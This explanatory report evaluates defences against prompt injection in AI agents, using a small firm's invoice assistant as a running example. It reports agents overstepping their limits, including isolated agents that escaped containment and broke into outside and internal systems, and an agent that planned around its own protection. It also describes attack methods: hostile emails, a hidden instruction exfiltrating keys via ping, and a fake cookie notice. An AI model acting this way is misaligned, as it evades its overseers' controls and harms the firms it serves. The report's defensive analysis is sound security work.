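Copty and colleagues used fixed attacks, as most tests of defences do, and a defence can do well against such attacks just by recognising their wording. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Ten of the defences address prompt injection and two address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used automated attacks and attacks from a competition with more than 500 participants.

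Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The automated attacks did far better:

| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marked or repeated text | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
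| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Monitor | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Spotlighting had allowed as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to succeed, and Meta SecAlign 2%. The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed, or to estimate how often one email would work. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, the detector's confidence score. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time.

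An attacker who can't see the agent or its defences can still improve an injection by trial and error. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this against ten defences on five models. The attacker learned only whether an injection worked, and another model revised each injection up to six times. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 0% for the fixed attack to 28% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's filter. Systems that enforce limits outside the model, such as CaMeL, generally held up better.

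A defence can also look better than it is because the agent's model already resists the attack. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would appear nearly perfect. On the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapting the attack raised its success rate against PIGuard only to 4.6%.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks work better when the user leaves more to outside text. A request may state the action and every detail, state the action but leave details to a document, or leave the action itself open ("do everything on my to-do list"). Against the PIGuard filter on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time on fully specified requests and 54.2% when the action was open. In an open task, the attacker can write the injection as ordinary data, so the filter has nothing suspicious to detect.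 The clerk's weekly request is in between, since it names the action but leaves the amounts to emails. Typing in each payment herself would be tedious and would remove most of the reason for having the assistant.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test of confidentiality, in which an adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings, all leaked every secret planted in the test. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a check would be harder to write for a supplier's price, which the assistant may send to one merchant but not another, than for the planted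 secrets used in this test.

Developers have begun to train models against attackers who adapt during training. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only this kind of training produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to agents. One stage of training searches for new and varied injections, and another rewards the agent for safely finishing the user's task despite them. Such methods are promising, but people other than their inventors need to test them. Baek and colleagues' review of agent security research lists limited adaptive testing of defences among the main weaknesses of the evidence.

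### How much the newest models have improved

Attacks succeed far less often against recent commercial models than they did in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's software. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection. Training seems to account for much of the progress, but developers publish too little about their methods for outsiders to tell how much.

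The improvement is uneven across versions of the same model. Schneier on Security quotes results in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against the Sol version of GPT-5.6, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A firm that switches to a cheaper version may therefore double its risk, even if it changes nothing else.

The setting affects an attack's success even more. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, and Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%.

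These tests allow the attacker far less effort than Nasr and colleagues did, so the low rates do not rule out that a determined attacker could still get through. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that frontier models and leading defences remained vulnerable to adaptive injection. A low rate over 15 attempts is still valuable to the furniture maker, because few thieves would work for days to steal a £4,180 payment. A bank would have to expect more persistent attackers.

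### Why most alarms can be false

Filters and monitors also flag some harmless text, and because attacks are rare, even a low rate of these mistakes can make most alarms false. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions in 2000, as *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts. *PromptShield* (2025) applies it to prompt injection and concludes that keeping false alarms low matters more than catching every attack.

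Suppose the invoice assistant reads 10,000 emails, and 10 of them contain an injection. The firm's filter catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails.

- It catches 9 of the 10 injections.
- It wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless emails.
- Of its 109 alarms, 9 are genuine, or about 8%.

In general, if a share *b* of the texts are attacks, the filter catches a share *t* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless texts, then the share of alarms that are genuine is:

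precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Catching every injection would barely help, because there would still be about 100 false alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate *f* helps a lot. At 0.1%, about 47% of the alarms would be genuine, and at 0.01%, or one harmless email in 10,000, about 90% would be.

Real detectors show the same effect. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a classifier whose precision falls from 89.3% when one text in ten is an injection to 7.0% when one in a thousand is. Precision falls this far even though both figures imply a false-alarm rate of at most about 1.3%. The classifier did much worse on harmless texts that are hard to tell from attacks, where catching even half the attacks meant flagging at least 15.5% of these texts. A supplier's email saying "please use the new address from now on" may well be a text of this kind.

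The false alarms also add up within a task. If the assistant reads 30 emails for Friday's payment run and the filter has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, if the mistakes are independent. The share of attack-free tasks with at least one flagged result is therefore a useful second measure. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports it for detectors tested on the results of agents' tools.

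The harm from a false alarm depends on how the firm responds. If the program blocks every flagged email, the assistant never sees about 100 harmless ones, some of which will be invoices. If the clerk instead spends five minutes checking each of the 109 alarms, the work takes her about nine hours, and she may start dismissing alarms unread. Either way, the firm loses some availability to protect integrity. Someone with a grudge could also set off the filter on purpose to delay payments.

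Ma and colleagues found that, with no attacks present, PIGuard and Protect AI's filter cut the number of tasks agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model. PIGuard's developers had specifically trained it to avoid flagging harmless text that contains suspicious words, so false alarms are evidently hard to train away.

### What the defences are good for

A filter stops careless attackers even if a skilled one can beat it. Many of the injections that Forcepoint found on live web pages used stock phrases, and a filter should catch most of those. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tried, but they still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. A monitor can also give the firm a record of what it flagged, which would help an investigator find the email behind a wrong payment.

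Adding filters gives less protection than multiplying their miss rates would predict. If two filters each missed 10% of attacks independently, together they would miss 1%. But an attacker who adapts looks for text that gets past both, and Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded against several filters at once.

How much a filter helps the furniture maker depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. With the invented numbers used earlier, a filter that stopped 70% of the emails thieves actually send would reduce the expected loss per email from about £8 to £2.50 if the assistant can only prepare drafts, and from £1,200 to £360 if it can release a week's payments unchecked. Even with the filter, the assistant that can release payments would be far more dangerous than an unfiltered one that can only draft them.

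The firm can also reduce the delay false alarms cause by having the program show a warning next to a suspicious draft instead of blocking the email. The clerk then only has to compare one account number with the register, which takes seconds and doesn't hold up the other payments. This only works if the reply hasn't been sent yet. Willison (2026) thinks developers' training has made injection much harder, but even after a test in which 6,000 attempts failed, he advised against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

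## Can the surrounding software protect the three properties when the model is fooled?

Ordinary software around the model can make some harmful actions impossible, even when the model obeys an attacker. The software checks where each piece of data came from and where it is about to go, and an attacker can't change either by rewording an email. But these checks don't show whether a permitted action is right. They also stop some legitimate work, so a firm that uses them gives up some availability to protect confidentiality and integrity.

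*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, other companies and several universities, compares the model to a program running on an operating system. The operating system treats the program as untrusted, so it checks every request to open a file. For an agent, a small piece of ordinary code called a reference monitor would likewise allow or refuse each action.

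The monitor has to cover every route an attack could take. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for the user's approval before running many of the commands that could contact an unknown server, but its developers had mistakenly let it run "ping" without asking. A researcher showed that an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent use ping to send out the user's secret keys.

### Least privilege, Bell-LaPadula and Biba

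Most of the rules that such a monitor enforces date from the 1970s. **Least privilege**, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, means giving each program and user only the permissions their job requires. This is harder with an agent, because its job changes with every request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The agent needs to write in one comment box and nowhere else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent only needs to read. The software could clear the context and work out new permissions for each request, which is secure, but the agent would lose everything it had learned.

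**Bell-LaPadula** is a set of rules for secrecy that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published in 1973. Data and programs have ranked levels, such as public and secret. A program may not read data above its own level or write to a level below it. The ban on writing to lower levels stops a program that has read a secret from copying it into a public file, whether by mistake or because of an attack.

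The **Biba** model, named after Kenneth Biba, reverses these rules to protect integrity. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself, or change data more trustworthy than itself. Under this strict version, the invoice assistant couldn't read suppliers' emails. Kenneth Biba also described a looser version, in which a program may read anything, but reading less trustworthy data lowers it to that data's level. Under that version, the assistant could read the emails, but after the first one it could no longer prepare payments.

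The NCSC's advice on prompt injection is close to Biba's looser version. David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. He credits the idea to an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A supplier may send the furniture maker an invoice but may not look up other suppliers' prices or prepare payments, so a model reading the supplier's email shouldn't be able to do those things either. Followed literally, this advice would stop the assistant from doing its job. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this problem by keeping the emails away from the model that chooses the actions.

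### How labels combine

Both systems use information-flow control, which means that the software attaches labels for secrecy and trustworthiness to data and enforces rules on where the data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper that introduced FIDES, start with two labels of each kind. Data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and public (L) or secret (H). When the software combines data, the output takes the highest secrecy and the lowest trust of its inputs:

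(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

The symbol "⊔" stands for this combination. For example, a summary based on a supplier's bank details (trusted and secret) and an advertisement (untrusted and public) is untrusted and secret.

A secrecy label can also list the people who may read the data. Only people on every input's list may then read the output. One timber merchant's price might have the label {staff, merchant A} and a competitor's price {staff, merchant B}, so an email based on both may go only to {staff}. This would stop the assistant from telling one merchant what another charges, which a simple "secret" label couldn't do.

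Labels tend to spread too far when a language model processes the data. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the software has to assume that all of them did. After the assistant reads a few emails, everything it writes is labeled untrusted and hardly anyone is allowed to read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. When Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to a standard agent, the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20%.

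### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" design from 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process, which would work like this for the invoice assistant:

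1. The planning model reads the clerk's request but none of the emails. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a detail from an email, such as the amount due, the interpreter passes the email to a second model that has no tools. This model returns only the detail.
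4. The interpreter stores the detail with labels for its sources and permitted readers. The planning model never sees it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the tool, the details going into it and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.

A hostile email can still fool the second model, but that model can at worst return a false detail. It can't add a step to the plan. This separation alone stops any attack that needs a tool the plan doesn't use. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests are of this kind. The policies in step 5 are for the rest, which include the thief's email because the plan for paying invoices already contains a payment.

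Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a policy for payments:

send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)

This rule lets the agent send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount came from an untrusted source. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan against rules like this before any tool runs, so the agent doesn't get halfway through a job before finding that a step breaks a rule.

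CaMeLoT can also check that something will eventually happen. One of its examples requires a security team's agent to resolve or escalate an incident before finishing. The furniture maker could require every plan to end with each invoice drafted or reported to the clerk. These rules give availability some protection, which secrecy and trust labels don't provide. However, CaMeLoT simplifies loops to analyse them, so it may reject some safe plans.

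### How FIDES works

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, the software hides the data and shows the model only a name for it, such as "email 3, body". The model can pass the hidden data to another tool by name without reading it.

Sometimes a task depends on the content of the text. The model can open the text, but this lowers the trust level of the context and may rule out later actions. Or it can have a separate model without tools answer a question about the text from a limited set of answers. The answer to "Does this email ask us to change a bank account?" is yes or no, which carries one bit of information. A firm might accept one bit from a stranger but not a paragraph, because a yes or no can't contain an instruction.

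FIDES then applies two main policies before a tool call:

- **For integrity**, an action with real consequences must come from a trusted context and use trusted details. A firm can relax this for particular details, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message.
- **For confidentiality**, everyone who will receive the data must be on its list of permitted readers.

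### The invoice example with labels

Suppose the firm adopts the payment rule from *CaMeLoT* for its drafts. The rule blocks the payment to the thief, whose account number came from an email. But it also blocks the genuine £4,180 payment to the timber merchant, because the amount came from an email. Even the account number in the register isn't clearly trusted, because the assistant looked it up using the supplier's name on the invoice, and whoever writes that name controls which account number comes back. Strict labelling would therefore mark the number as untrusted, and the assistant could never pay an invoice.

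The firm needs an exception. Security researchers call it endorsement when someone decides to treat some untrusted data as trusted for a specific purpose. The firm could accept any account number from the register, since the finance manager has approved them all. It could also accept amounts from emails, since the clerk checks the drafts before releasing them.

| Proposed draft | Source of the account number | Strict rule | Rule with exceptions |
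|---|---|---|---|
| £4,180 to the merchant's usual account | Register | Refuse | Allow |
| £4,180 to the thief's account | Thief's email | Refuse | Refuse |
| £4,180 to the merchant's new account, after it has really changed banks | Merchant's email | Refuse | Refuse |
| £41,800 to the merchant's usual account, from an invoice with a false amount | Register | Refuse | Allow |

With the exceptions, the firm can pay its normal bills, and the thief gets nothing however convincing the email is. In the formula for expected loss, *u* is the chance that nobody stops the harmful action. The account rule reduces *u* to zero for this kind of theft, so the expected loss no longer depends on how often the model falls for the email.

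The honest merchant with a new bank account has to wait, because its email has the same labels as the thief's. Only human approval can separate the two cases. The finance manager calls the merchant on a known number and, if the change is genuine, updates the register. The next draft then passes the rule. The call helps because it brings in information from outside the email. Rereading the email and clicking "approve" would add very little.

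### How many tasks the agents still complete

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and one of the strongest standard attacks. The last four columns show the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
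| Standard, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack on either agent. (AgentDojo recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues examined them and concluded that none was a real breach.) Averaged over the four settings, the standard agent's completion rate fell from 84% to 42% with checks, while FIDES completed 50% of tasks with them. Hiding untrusted data therefore recovered only part of the loss. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's lead grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

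The published figures for CaMeL vary. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, which is the figure in the first version of CaMeL's paper, from March 2025. The revised version of June 2025 gives 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other researchers who ran CaMeL in 2026 got lower results when its policies were on:

| Test | System | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
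|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, banking only | CaMeL, policies off | 67% and 71%, depending on the model | 5 of 622 completed runs |
| Garby and colleagues, banking only | CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% with both models | 0 of 588 completed runs |
| *SecureClaw*, all four settings | CaMeL, adapted | 30% (29 of 97) | 0 of 629 |

Neither test is neutral, because both teams were comparing CaMeL with a system of their own. *SecureClaw* (2026) also had to adapt CaMeL's software to fit the test, which may have reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed. Banking is a particularly hard setting for these systems. There were also only 16 different banking tasks, so the 37.5% has a margin of error of about 27 points either way. Still, in all the tests, the separation between the two models stopped nearly all the attacks and the policies stopped the rest, but the policies also kept many tasks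 from being completed.

Garby and colleagues tried to recover these tasks with an agent called Randori, which decides on its exceptions while it writes the plan, before it reads anything untrusted. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file. When the agent was not allowed any exceptions, these two attacks also failed, but two models' completion rates fell by 10 to 13 percentage points.

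### Does the cost fall as models improve?

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. It tested five models with and without CaMeL, using a setup in which one agent hands out parts of a professional task to four specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, probably because stronger models are better at writing a complete plan in advance. All these runs had CaMeL's data policies switched off, so the reduction would be larger with them on.

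The same study shows why the measured benefit can look small for a recent model. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Fable 5, and in none of 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that these were standard attacks and that an attacker who adapted might do better. Even so, a firm that uses GPT-5.5 would notice CaMeL's drawbacks every day and might never see it stop an attack.

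Planning ahead is much harder when an agent works by looking at a screen, because a pop-up or a slow page can change what it should do next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches for everything that might happen. These plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about 5 and 4 in plans for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, though some small open models did better than before.

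### Simpler designs

A firm doesn't need a full labelling system to limit what a fooled model can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has taken it in, must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
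|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, by influencing the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its series of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives only a restricted answer | Make that model misjudge the attacker's own document |
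| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads outside data | Supply a false detail |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Supply a false detail or false text |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal, such as a database search |

One of their examples is an agent that looks through files for the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In a careless design, one hostile file could make the agent send private files to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. The hostile file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but the attacker could have done the same with a fake invoice.

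Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. It adapts Willison's lethal trifecta so that it covers harmful changes as well as theft. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes input from untrusted sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task requires all three, the agent should not work without supervision. The invoice assistant has all three, and the clerk supervises only its drafts. Under this rule, the firm should either remove the assistant's permission to send email or have the clerk approve each message. As a compromise, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from an industry body for AI developers, suggests letting email agents send messages only to approved recipients.

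The Rule of Two is easy to apply, but it counts permissions without measuring how much harm they could do. An agent that reads public comments and can edit a firm's website passes if it can't access anything sensitive, yet a stranger's comment might get it to announce that the firm has closed.

### Attacks that the rules permit

**False content.** A plan that sends the day's calendar to the boss will send it to the right person, but a hostile calendar entry can change what the message says. The inflated £41,800 invoice works the same way. Foerster and colleagues also showed that false content can steer an agent between branches already in its plan. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advert, and the agent clicked it because the plan included a step for dismissing such notices. The click took the agent to the attacker's site, even though no one had added an instruction to the plan.

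**Lost labels.** In a system of several agents, one agent's output can become another's instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The database contained a hostile instruction. The first agent fetched the data and the second summarised it, and both followed their plans. But the second agent put the summary into its request to the third, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted. The third agent also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with separate channels for instructions and data, which reduced task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

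Garby and colleagues found flaws in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program starts with a public note that the customer is rich, and changes it to "not rich" only if the balance is low. CaMeL marks the note as secret if the program changes it. If the balance is high, the note stays public, even though it now reveals that the balance isn't low. They avoid such flaws in their own system by proving mathematically that its labels follow every flow of information. The proof covers secrecy even when the plan makes exceptions for untrusted data, but it doesn't show that those exceptions are sensible.

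### Plans that depend on untrusted data

Some requests give the agent no plan to protect. If the clerk writes "deal with whatever the suppliers are asking for", the right actions depend on the emails. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depended on the data in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES deliberately blocks most of these, because the attacker may have written the file.

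An agent can also bypass its own protection to be useful. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, the user told CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, which could carry out almost any instruction the file might contain. The program followed the rule that untrusted text can't change the plan, but it let the text choose every action, and an attack succeeded when the policies were off.

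The invoice assistant's main task is easier, because the plan is the same every week and only the number of invoices and their details vary. The plan might need an extra branch for a supplier who puts two orders on one bill. It could pass any message the planner didn't foresee to the clerk, which is slower but safe.

### Who writes the policies

Every guarantee depends on a policy that matches what the firm wants. CaMeL's policies are Python functions, one for each tool. Tallam and Miller, from a security company, warn that a large organisation with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. The furniture maker has only four resources to protect, but some of its rules are still hard to write as code. To enforce the rule on correspondence, for example, a program has to work out which supplier a letter concerns.

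A language model could translate such rules into code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody can yet prove that the code matches the rules, because the rules are in ordinary language and may be ambiguous. A translation error would also be easy to miss, because the software would enforce the wrong rule exactly as written. A person can at least read a written policy before it takes effect and correct it once for every later task, which is an advantage over a rule that exists only in a model's training.

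### Approval and tired approvers

Most of these designs leave the difficult cases to a person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and the Frontier Model Forum worries that people who click through approvals without reading them create an illusion of oversight. Neither source measures how often people do this when supervising agents.

Better rules probably also make human approval much more reliable, because they reduce the number of requests. Suppose the assistant prepares 40 drafts a week. Under the strict payment rule, the clerk would have to approve an exception for all 40, and after a few months without a fraud she would have little reason to look closely. With the exceptions for the register and for amounts, the software would stop only drafts with an account number that didn't come from the register. There might be one or two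 of those a month, and the finance manager could phone about each one.

Tallam and Miller suggest dividing actions by risk. An agent could read harmless data freely, ask for a quick confirmation before it uses untrusted data to change the user's own files, and need stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. They don't test whether this reduces careless approvals. The information shown to the person is likely to matter too. Instead of just asking "Allow this action?", the software could give the clerk something to check, such as "The register has a different account number for this supplier."

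### Are hard limits necessary?

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that protection can be guaranteed only with ordinary code that enforces the rules and a record of each text's source that an attacker can't forge. They reason that an attacker can imitate any cue in the text that a model uses to recognise instructions. They accept that these measures aren't sufficient for safety, because someone with permission to send email can still send a harmful message.

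The argument is sound, but it shows only that the chance of a successful attack is above zero. If a firm can correct the resulting mistake, the low attack success rates measured on the newest models may be good enough, even without a guarantee that every attack will fail.

Hard limits can also fail if they don't cover everything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents ran in isolation for internal training and evaluation, with some of their safeguards turned off. They had access to a shared service for downloading software packages, and used it to reach the wider internet and communicate with each other. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, though no outside attacker was directing them. The paper blames the way OpenAI built the limits, not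 the idea of having them. That is fair, but it also means that an overlooked flaw in any service the agent can reach may undo the protection the limits are supposed to guarantee.

The Frontier Model Forum considers hard limits valuable but thinks that on their own they may reduce usefulness too much, so developers may want to add classifiers and other defences that rely on a model's judgement. The test results support combining the two, but the right balance depends on the task. An assistant that handles open-ended requests could lose a third or more of its usefulness under strict policies. For the furniture maker, a rule that payments go only to accounts in the register would delay payments to suppliers that are new or have changed banks, but the finance manager already has to make a phone call in those cases.

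## Are three properties enough for AI agents?

Confidentiality, integrity and availability can describe almost any harm a redirected agent causes, as long as integrity covers the agent's behaviour as well as its data. They are less useful when an agent exceeds its limits without being attacked, or does harmless work that isn't its job. Some researchers keep the three properties and count a changed objective as a loss of integrity. Others divide integrity into parts or add new properties.

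Security specialists had a similar argument long before AI agents. Donn Parker, a security consultant, proposed six properties in *Fighting Computer Crime* (1998): the usual three, plus possession, authenticity and utility. A thief who takes an encrypted copy of a firm's files has possession of them, even if nobody ever reads them. If a firm loses its decryption key, its files lose their utility because it can't use them. These distinctions apply to agents too, since a thief could copy encrypted weights and an attacker can fake an email from a supplier. But the U.S. Code still lists three properties and puts authenticity under integrity. Adding a property is most useful if people would act differently because of it.

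### One game for all three properties

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) make the best formal case for keeping the triad. They describe any AI system as an "AIOracle" that learns from data and then produces a result from a prompt and a context. A rule called φ (phi) takes the prompt, context and result, and accepts or rejects the result. For the invoice assistant, φ would reject a draft to an account outside the register (integrity), an email that tells one merchant another's prices (confidentiality) and an empty answer (availability).

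They then define security through a game, as cryptographers do. The game is a thought experiment with exact rules:

1. The rules state what the attacker may do, such as inspect the model, alter its training data, send it trial prompts or plant text in its context.
2. The system learns from its data, including anything the attacker has altered.
3. The attacker chooses a prompt and, if the rules allow it, a context.
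4. The system produces a result.
5. The attacker wins if φ rejects the result, unless a second rule, ψ (psi), finds the win trivial.

It would be trivial, for example, to train a model on the claim that elephants can fly and then ask it whether they can.

Systems also produce bad results when nobody attacks them. Villa and colleagues call a system *p*-complete if φ accepts its results with probability at least *p* when there is no attacker. They measure the attacker's advantage against this baseline:

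Adv = Pr(attacker wins) − (1 − *p*)

Suppose φ accepts 95% of the assistant's results under ordinary conditions and rejects the other 5%. If an attacker can make the assistant produce a result that φ rejects 30% of the time, the attacker's advantage is 0.30 − 0.05, or 25 percentage points. A system is secure to within ε if no attacker with realistic computing power can gain an advantage greater than ε.

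The game covers a changed objective without a fourth property, because φ rejects any harmful result the changed objective leads to. It also lets a developer divide the work between two AIs, with one proposing results that meet some of the conditions in φ and the other checking the rest. If the two have completeness *p*₁ and *p*₂, their combined completeness is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1. Two AIs that each work 95% of the time would therefore work together at least 90% of the time.

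But φ can contain any condition, so the same game would work as well with Parker's six properties. The game shows that one definition can hold all three properties, but not that three is the right number. A win for the attacker also doesn't reveal which property failed. And φ has no input for time, so it would accept a correct draft that arrived after Friday's payment run unless the result recorded when the system produced it.

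### A conflict between secrecy and learning

Villa and colleagues also use their framework to argue that existing ways of keeping training data confidential conflict with completeness. They use a common test of confidentiality in which the attacker chooses all but one of *n* training examples, plus two candidates for the last one. The developer trains the model with one of the candidates, and the attacker inspects the model and guesses which. If no attacker can guess correctly with probability above ½ + ε, the model reveals little about any single example.

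Their proof uses a model that learns to tell cats from dogs:

1. Train the model on *n* correctly labelled pictures. It classifies a new picture correctly with probability *p*.
2. Swap the label on one training picture and train again. Because the model can reveal so little about one example, the probability of its giving the original correct answer can change by at most 2ε.
3. Swap the other labels one at a time. After *n* swaps, the probability has changed by at most 2*n*ε.
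4. Every cat now has the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat". A model that learns these labels equally well gives the original correct answer with probability 1 − *p*.
5. So *p* − (1 − *p*) ≤ 2*n*ε, which means that *p* ≤ ½ + *n*ε.

With 1,000 pictures and an ε of 0.00001, the model can be right at most 51% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With an ε of 0.001, the limit is 150%, which has no effect because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The proof therefore rules out a useful model with near-perfect secrecy for every training example, but a useful model may still be possible with weaker protection.

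In practice, few developers need to keep every example secret. Villa and colleagues suggest removing confidential data before training, handling it separately, or having φ reject results that reveal it. Each option requires someone to identify which information is confidential. In a firm's correspondence, what counts as confidential again depends on who is asking and why.

### Dividing integrity into parts

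Baek and colleagues keep confidentiality and availability but replace general integrity with four more specific properties:

| Property | What it requires | How the invoice assistant could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal integrity | The agent pursues its authorised objective, within its limits, without an attacker redirecting it | It collects prices for a competitor |
| State and knowledge integrity | Nobody makes unauthorised changes to its observations, memory or knowledge | Its memory contains a false note about a supplier's bank |
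| Action and authorisation integrity | Its actions stay within the authority it has been given | It drafts a payment to an account outside the register |
| Interaction and trust integrity | It treats information and instructions according to their source and authority | It treats a stranger's email as an order from the finance manager |

They also add oversight and accountability, meaning that supervisors can see who or what took an important action and can stop it. For agents that control machines, they add physical safety.

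The best argument for this division is that the four kinds of integrity can fail separately and need different checks. Restoring a backup can repair the assistant's memory, but it won't stop the assistant from following instructions in the next hostile email. Checking each action separately can also miss a series of permitted actions that together exceed the agent's authority. Looking up a price and sending an email are both part of the assistant's job, but together they can leak the price to a competitor.

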